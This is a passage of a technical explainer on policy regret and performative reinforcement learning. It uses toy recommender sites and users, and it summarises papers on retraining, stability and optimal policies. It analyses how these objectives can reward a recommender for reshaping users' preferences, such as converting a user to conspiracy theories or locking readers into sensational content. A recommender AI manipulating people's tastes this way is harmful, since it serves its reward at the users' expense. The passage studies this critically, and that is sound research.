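Under these conditions, both players also have low policy regret. A stable opponent would have behaved almost the same if the learner had acted differently in the last m rounds. Holding the opponent's actions constant therefore gives nearly the same result as letting the opponent react.

This is less reassuring about people whose tastes change. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues use a version of policy regret that changes only the learner's last m actions. In a memory-bounded environment this makes no difference, but a learning opponent can remember everything. A user whose tastes shifted very slightly with each recommendation would count as stable, yet could have very different tastes after thousands of them. The theorem also assumes that each player's payoffs are fixed, which excludes changes in θ. It therefore fits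 a user whose wants are changing less well than one who is learning which of the app's suggestions to trust.

### Policy equilibrium

When both players have low external regret, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action if the other carried on as before. For players with low policy regret, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a counterpart that accounts for how the other player would react to the switch.

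With a memory of one, each player follows a rule that maps the other's last action to their own next action. Let f be player 1's rule and g player 2's, and let π be a probability distribution over pairs of rules (f, g). If the players have just played actions a and b, their next actions are f(b) and g(a). Repeating this produces a long-run pattern of play, σ. If player 1 instead always played a, player 2 would respond with g(a), producing a different pattern, σ_a. The distribution π is a *policy equilibrium* if some long-run pattern σ satisfies

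E_σ[u₁] ≥ E_{σ_a}[u₁] for every fixed action a,

and the corresponding condition holds for player 2.

The website illustrates this if we treat the reader as player 2, who trusts the site after a quality item, distrusts it after clickbait, and is equally happy either way. Always showing quality is then part of a policy equilibrium, because the site earns 0.6 and would earn only 0.2 if it switched to clickbait for good. But it isn't part of a coarse correlated equilibrium, because clickbait would earn 1 if the reader's trust stayed the same. The site shows only clickbait in every coarse correlated equilibrium of this game, since clickbait earns more from both trusting and distrustful readers. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues give a similar example with different payoffs.

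When both sides have low policy regret, their play approaches the set of policy equilibria. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria don't correspond to any coarse correlated equilibrium. Low policy regret therefore allows outcomes that depend on each side expecting the other to react. For example, a site may avoid clickbait because it expects to lose its readers' trust by showing it.

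### Opponents who react to hidden information

A *partially observable Markov game* adds a hidden state to such problems. The learner and its opponent play episodes of H steps, and each player sees only part of the state. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026), the opponent's behaviour in an episode depends on the policies the learner used in that episode and the m − 1 before it. Policy regret compares the learner's reward with what the best fixed policy would have earned against the opponent's settled response to that policy.

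The learner keeps a set of models that fit its data, picks the policy with the highest value under any of them, and follows it for a long stretch of episodes. It discards the first m − 1 episodes of each stretch, while the opponent is still adjusting. It ends the stretch early if the new data contradict the model that made the policy look good. Without that check, the learner could follow a badly chosen policy for a large share of the game.

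Over T episodes, the policy regret is at most of order

H √(β̄ d_E T) + mH log T,

up to logarithmic factors. Here β̄ measures the statistical uncertainty in the models. The Eluder dimension, d_E, roughly measures how often a model that fits all past data can still be wrong about a new policy. Arora also proves that no algorithm can do better than order √(d_E T), so the dependence on T and d_E is the best possible. The lower bound uses an opponent that never reacts, so it doesn't settle how much regret the opponent's memory must cause.

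This √T rate doesn't contradict the T^{2/3} limit for bandits, which relies on rewards that change unpredictably over time. In Arora's game, the world and the opponent's way of reacting follow fixed rules that the learner can estimate. The √T rate also requires that the opponent's behaviour change smoothly with the learner's policy and that the observations reveal enough about the hidden state. Even then, finding the best policy may take too much computation.

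The result extends to opponents whose memory fades instead of stopping after m episodes. If the influence of a past policy shrinks by 10% with each episode, and the game lasts a million episodes, the memory setting is 146, so the learner discards 145 episodes after each change of policy. This version might fit a person whose tastes slowly return to normal better than the version with a strict memory limit.

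### What policy regret means for changing preferences

Policy regret looks like the better measure for a recommender, because external regret ignores how a different policy would have changed the user. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) argues this using simulated users who find new content more engaging at first. An algorithm that minimises external regret keeps showing them new content, while one that minimises policy regret finds the content that suits them best in the long run. But the simulation assumes that users' underlying preferences never change, so a recommender can't do better by changing them.

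Bob's case shows what can happen without that assumption. His θ depends only on the system's previous action, so he is an environment with a memory of one step. Under real-time reward, the averages after the first step are:

| Policy | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 100 | 0 | 0 |

External regret doesn't distinguish between the policies, because each is the best response to Bob as that policy has shaped him. Policy regret is lower for converting him. Playing in blocks of three or more steps would also lead a learner to convert Bob, because doing so gives a higher total reward within three steps.

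The first term of policy regret is the same whatever the learner does, so in a given environment, minimising policy regret means maximising total reward. Under real-time reward, policy regret therefore penalises a site for spoiling its readers' tastes, but it also rewards a system for making a person easier to please. Arora, Dekel and Tewari don't discuss changing preferences, but this conclusion follows from their definition.

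Some studies of recommenders already use benchmarks of this kind. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) scores each recommendation by how well it matches the user's preferences at that moment. It measures regret against always showing the best single item, scored by the preferences the user would have developed from seeing only that item. A recommender can therefore reduce its regret by moving the user's preferences closer to what it shows.

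*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) finds evidence that people's preferences changed during experiments with comics, and recommends comparing algorithms with an adaptive policy rather than the best fixed arm. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) uses a stronger benchmark, the best of all deterministic policies. A stronger benchmark makes low regret harder to achieve with a simpler policy, although the policy that earns the most stays the same. If the best policy works by changing the user, a learner with low regret against this benchmark must do almost as well, which may require changing the user too.

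Whichever kind of regret we use, we still have to choose which self's preferences determine the rewards. If we score every step by natural Bob's table, the system's earlier actions no longer affect its rewards, and the environment becomes oblivious. The two regrets are then equal, at 0 for always doing nothing and 110 a step for always showing him theories. Fixing θ doesn't always make the environment oblivious. In Charlie's case, the assistant's earlier actions still affect how much water he drinks, so making him anxious still has lower policy regret under his original preferences.

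## Where does repeated retraining lead when each policy changes the reward?

A company that retrains its recommender every month trains each version on an audience that the previous version helped shape. If the audience always responded the same way, repeated retraining could work like policy iteration and reach the best policy. But when the audience changes with every version, retraining may settle on a poor policy or never settle.

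In performative reinforcement learning, each policy π produces its own MDP, M(π). Mandal and colleagues extended this from performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. For example, a bank that charges people more because it expects them to default may make them more likely to default. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because a change in the transitions also changes which states a given policy reaches.

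### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π′, M(π)) be the expected discounted reward from following π′ in the environment that π produces. A policy π_S is *performatively stable* if

V(π_S, M(π_S)) ≥ V(π′, M(π_S)) for every policy π′.

A company that deploys π_S and retrains on the results has no reason to change it. A policy π_P is *performatively optimal* if

V(π_P, M(π_P)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every policy π′.

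We test stability by evaluating each rival policy in the environment that π_S has produced, and optimality by evaluating each rival in the environment it would itself produce. External regret and policy regret differ in the same way.

Mandal and colleagues show that the two kinds of policy can differ even with a single state. In their example, an agent plays action a with probability q and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of ½ − εq and action b gives ½ + εq, where ε is a small positive number. Whenever q is above zero, b gives more, so the only stable policy always plays b and earns ½ per step. If the agent instead plays a with probability ¼, the reward for b rises and the agent earns ½ + ε/8 per step on average.

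### Three sites

Three invented sites show what can happen when a company retrains. Each site's only choice is p, the share of its items that are sensational. The rest are quality items.

| Site | A sensational item pays | A quality item pays | Stable policies | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.9 − 0.7p | p = 0, 0.5 or 1 | p = 0, earning 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 + 0.7p | 0.9 − 0.7p | p = 0, 3/7 or 1 | p = 1, earning 1.0 |
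| C | 1 − p | 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.3, earning 0.49 |

On Site A, readers who see more sensational items come to like them more and to like quality items less. If the site shows only quality items, each yields a reward of 0.9, and a sensational item would yield 0.3. If it shows only sensational items, each yields 0.8, and a quality item would yield 0.2. Both policies are therefore stable under retraining, although the second yields a lower reward.

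Suppose Site A happens to start with 60% sensational items. Its records show that they pay 0.6 each and quality items pay 0.48, so the next version shows only sensational items. It then earns 0.8 per item and never returns to quality, because its new records predict that quality would pay only 0.2. The same thing happens from any starting share above 0.5. (An even mix is also stable, but the slightest departure from it sends retraining to one extreme or the other.)

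Site B differs only in that sensational items gain more from exposure. The optimal policy is therefore to show only sensational items, which earns 1.0 per item. But readers of a quality-only site would give sensational items just 0.3. The site earns 1.0 only after it has changed their tastes, so a company that starts with quality items and retrains never discovers this.

On Site C, sensational items lose their appeal as readers see more of them. If the site starts by showing only quality items, the predicted reward for sensational items is 1, so it switches entirely to them. Their reward then falls to 0, and the site switches back. For as long as it retrains, it alternates between earning 0.4 from quality items and 0 from sensational ones.

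A mix with 60% sensational items is stable on Site C because both kinds of item then yield a reward of 0.4. The average reward is highest with 30% sensational items, when each of them yields 0.7 and the average is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49. This optimum isn't stable, because the records would make it look as if showing only sensational items would yield 0.7.

### How regularisation stops the cycling

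Site C jumps between extremes because even a small difference in reward makes it switch completely. Mandal and colleagues prevent such jumps with a penalty on the *occupancy measure*, d(s, a), which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. After each deployment, the learner chooses the d that maximises

Σ d(s, a) · r_t(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²,

where r_t is the reward function that the latest policy produced. The squared terms make it costly to concentrate on a few actions, and λ sets how costly. The chosen d must also be possible under the latest transitions, so the visits to each state must equal the expected starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. To turn d into a policy, the learner takes each action in proportion to d(s, a).

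If we count only the current item (γ = 0), Site C's occupancy measure is just p and 1 − p, and its next share of sensational items is

½ + (0.6 − p)/(2λ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a site that starts at 0 moves to 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, and converges to about 0.53. With λ = 0.25, it still cycles between 0 and 1. The site converges for any λ above 0.5.

On Site A, however, regularisation makes the outcome worse. With λ = 1, each round of retraining reduces the distance from an even mix by 40%, wherever the site starts. The site therefore ends up showing half of each and earns 0.55, less than it would at either extreme. Any penalty strong enough to bring every starting point to the same policy removes the possibility of two stable policies.

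### The convergence theorem

The theorem assumes that similar policies produce similar environments. For any two occupancy measures d and d′,

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖,

where r_d and P_d are the rewards and transitions that d produces. With S states, Mandal and colleagues require

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the regularised problem's stable solution by at most μ, where μ is the right-hand side divided by λ. If μ = ½ and γ = 0.9, retraining comes within 0.01 of that solution in at most 31 rounds.

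They work with occupancy measures because a policy's value is not a simple function of its action probabilities, and a mix of two optimal policies may not be optimal. The unregularised value is linear in the occupancy measure d, so the optimal solutions form a convex set. A standard fixed-point theorem shows that a stable solution exists whenever the sensitivity assumption holds, but it doesn't guarantee that retraining will find one, as Site C illustrates.

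The set of possible occupancy measures changes whenever the transitions do, which complicates the proof of convergence. The proof therefore uses the *dual* problem, which replaces the constraints with one number per state, roughly the value of an extra visit to that state. These numbers are unconstrained, and the penalty ensures that they shift only slightly when the environment does.

In one round of retraining, two similar occupancy measures produce similar environments, which have similar dual solutions, which give similar occupancy measures for the next round. If λ is large enough, each round brings the two measures closer together, so repeated retraining must converge to a single fixed point.

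After each deployment, a learner can take one small step in the direction that improves the regularised objective, instead of solving the whole problem. It then moves to the nearest occupancy measure that is possible under the new transitions. This gradient version also converges if the step size is 1/λ, λ is large enough and the transitions respond weakly enough to the policy.

The version for finite samples needs one more assumption. The deployed policy is the learner's only source of data, so it must take every action the best policy would take, and not too much less often. Let B be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action to how often the deployed policy does. If a site shows sensational items 1% of the time when it would be best to show only those, the ratio is 100. The required number of samples grows with B² and with 1/δ⁴, where δ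 is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples.

These conditions are far stricter than some problems need. On Site C, the theorem requires a λ of about 17, but anything above 0.5 works. The requirement also tightens quickly as the horizon grows, because it depends on a power of 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a one-state problem with fixed transitions would satisfy the theorem's conditions only if ε_r were below about 0.000004.

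Regularised retraining solves an altered problem, so Mandal and colleagues also bound how far its solution is from being stable or optimal for the original rewards. Both gaps shrink to zero as the environment's response to the policy shrinks to zero, so the bounds are most useful for systems that barely change their users. On Site A, where tastes respond strongly, they don't rule out retraining ending up at 0.55.

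### The grid-world experiment

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a grid where a learner chooses which way a shared character moves. Several other agents can vote to override the move, with a penalty of 0.05 each time they intervene. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the penalty is 0.01 or 0.02 for ordinary squares and 0.5 for dangerous ones. The other agents' interventions can be unnecessary or harmful because they plan using inaccurate maps. In these maps, every square except the start and goal has a 30% chance of having its type redrawn at random.

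These agents choose new responses each time the learner's policy changes. The parameter β controls how sharply they favour their best option, and so how abruptly the learner's environment can change. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the agents responded smoothly but did not converge at β = 200. With β = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and larger values of λ sped up convergence.

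The gradient version converged for small step sizes, fastest when the step size was near 1/λ, and diverged for large ones. When the learner had only samples, it got closer to the stable solution as the number of samples grew. These results agree with the theory about when retraining converges, but the team did not compare the stable policies with the performatively optimal ones, so it is unclear from the results whether retraining converges to a good policy.

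### More states than a table can hold

If a theorem's requirements grow with the number of states, a real recommender has too many states to meet them. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) describe each state and action by D known features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. Deploying a policy changes the coefficients of these functions, as when a news recommender changes how much its readers care about a topic.

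Regularised retraining still converges in this setting, and the number of samples it needs depends on the number of features, D, instead of the number of states. It grows with D⁵, so doubling the features can require 32 times as many samples. For problems small enough to list every state, the analysis also requires less regularisation than the earlier theorem. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, it requires roughly a million times less, ignoring constants.

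Mandal and Radanović assume that the coefficients change smoothly with the occupancy measure and that the environment responds only to the policy, so two occupancy measures with the same policy produce the same environment. The features must also distinguish any two possible occupancy measures. With finite samples, the deployed policy must cover the features that matter to the best policy. The sensitivity of the transitions also has a fixed upper limit, so increasing λ can't compensate for transitions that respond too strongly.

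### Reaching the optimal policy

To find a performatively optimal policy, the learner must account for how each change in its policy would change the environment. The algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) moves the current policy slightly in a random direction and slightly in the opposite one, then measures the total reward each version earns in the environment it produces. It repeats this in many directions to estimate which change would raise the total reward most. It then moves the policy part of the way towards the one that scores best under this estimate, while keeping every action's probability above a small minimum.

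On Site C, for example, a company showing 50% sensational items could test shares of 45% and 55%. These shares would earn 0.4675 and 0.4275 per item, respectively, so the company would reduce the share. Ordinary retraining would instead raise it to 100%, because sensational items earn 0.5 each at the current share and quality items earn 0.4.

This method requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, with no sudden changes in the rate of response, and that every policy visit every state often enough. Chen and Huang also add a bonus for random behaviour, again with strength λ, and λ must be large compared with the environment's response. Under these conditions, the regularised objective has no inferior peaks where the search could get stuck.

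Without this bonus, a search on Site B that starts from quality would stay there. With λ = 1, the objective has a single peak at about 58% sensational items, but that policy earns only 0.62 per item, compared with the true optimum of 1.0. The general condition requires a λ of about 4 here, which would bring the mix close to half and half. In the theorem, "performatively optimal" means optimal for the rewards plus the bonus. When tastes respond strongly to the policy, this can be far from optimal for the rewards alone.

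Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with retraining in a simulation with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. Both methods started with a policy that chooses all four actions equally often. Retraining kept this policy because every action has a reward of ¼ and the policy is stable. The new algorithm improved on it by choosing some actions more often, which raised the rewards for those actions. However, the starting policy made the test hard for retraining, and the comparison used only one environment.

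The algorithm also requires many policy evaluations. The number grows slightly faster than 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the optimum, and the simulation's settings imply about 800,000. Outside a simulation, each evaluation means deploying a policy and letting people respond to it, so a company would have to change its users many times to learn which changes increase its reward.

### Stability without smooth responses

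If people's responses can change abruptly, there may be no stable policy. Suppose sensational items give a reward of 1 while their share is below half and 0 otherwise, and quality items always give 0.4. The site should then switch entirely to sensational items whenever their share is below half, and entirely to quality items otherwise.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) lets the learner choose randomly among several policies before each episode. The environment responds to the policy chosen, not to the probabilities of choosing each one. The site could show 49% sensational items in 40% of episodes and 50% in the rest, for an average reward of 0.3976. In the environments these policies produce, showing only one kind of item, sensational or not, would give an average reward of 0.4. The site could therefore gain at most 0.0024 by switching, so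 the mixture is almost stable.

For a mixture m, the *global stability gap* is the most that a fixed policy could gain in this way:

max_π′ E_{π∼m}[ V(π′, M(π)) ] − E_{π∼m}[ V(π, M(π)) ].

The *local* gap replaces the first term with an estimate based on small changes. The estimate weights the benefit of a different action in each state by how often the deployed policies visit that state, even though a very different policy might visit it far more often. Mandal proves that Hedge, an algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well, can drive the local gap to zero without any assumption about how the environment responds. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 0.19 after a million deployments, where the highest possible value is 10.

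The two gaps differ when several changes help only if the learner makes them together. In Mandal's example, an agent must pass a series of stages to earn anything. One of its two actions is always safe, while the other may end the run, and the environment makes safe whichever action leaves the deployed policy worse off. (Mandal used an AI model, Fable 5, to generate this example.)

Suppose there are ten stages, each of two actions is equally likely to be the safe one, and the unsafe action fails 20% of the time. An agent that mixes the two almost evenly passes all ten stages with a probability of about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and changing its action at a single stage brings no gain on average. An agent that always takes the same action is certain to pass if that action is safe and passes with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if it is unsafe, for an average of 55%. The first agent's mixture is therefore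 locally but not globally stable, and no mixture in this example closes the global gap.

To bound the global gap, Mandal assumes that every policy's transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of one reference set. The probabilities can change abruptly within that range, and the rewards can change in any way. A different version of Hedge then reduces the gap to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³ in the long run. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, this bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. On Sites A, B and C the transitions never change, so the bound is zero.

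Mandal calls a remainder proportional to ε_P unavoidable when the learner sees only trajectories from its own policies, but the theorem supports this only for a limited number of trajectories. With unlimited data, the multi-stage example proves only that a smaller gap, proportional to ε_P², must remain. The paper also extends the local result to any number of learners without further assumptions. For global stability among several learners, it assumes a game in which a single function tracks every player's gains and changes smoothly with the deployed policies.

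### Credit for changing people

None of these forms of stability counts the effect that a different policy would have on people. If Site B starts with quality, stability gives it no reason to convert its readers, even though converting them would raise its reward from 0.9 to 1.0. Optimality does count that gain, so a company that searches for the optimal policy has a reason to convert them. The readers it starts with would score that policy at 0.3, but the calculation uses only the scores they give after their tastes have changed.

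A stable policy can still entrench a change that nobody intended. Suppose Site A normally shows only quality items, but during an election it shows 60% sensational items for a month. If it retrains on that month's records, it will switch to sensational items permanently. This resembles reward lock-in, except that the site itself produced the preferences being preserved. The optimal policy would return to quality items, because they earn 0.9 once readers have readjusted.

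But the optimal policy reverses the change only because doing so yields more reward. On Site B, the same month of sensational items would lead retraining to the optimal policy, and a company using either standard would leave its readers changed. The numbers would also be the same if the readers who liked quality had left rather than changed.

Going back may be harder in practice than the basic model suggests, because the model assumes that the environment depends only on the current policy. Mandal notes that Ben Rank and colleagues relaxed this assumption in 2024 by letting the environment adjust gradually over several deployments. If Site A's readers took a few months to regain their taste for quality, quality items would earn about 0.2 each in a one-week trial, against 0.8 for sensational items, and the company would probably end the trial.
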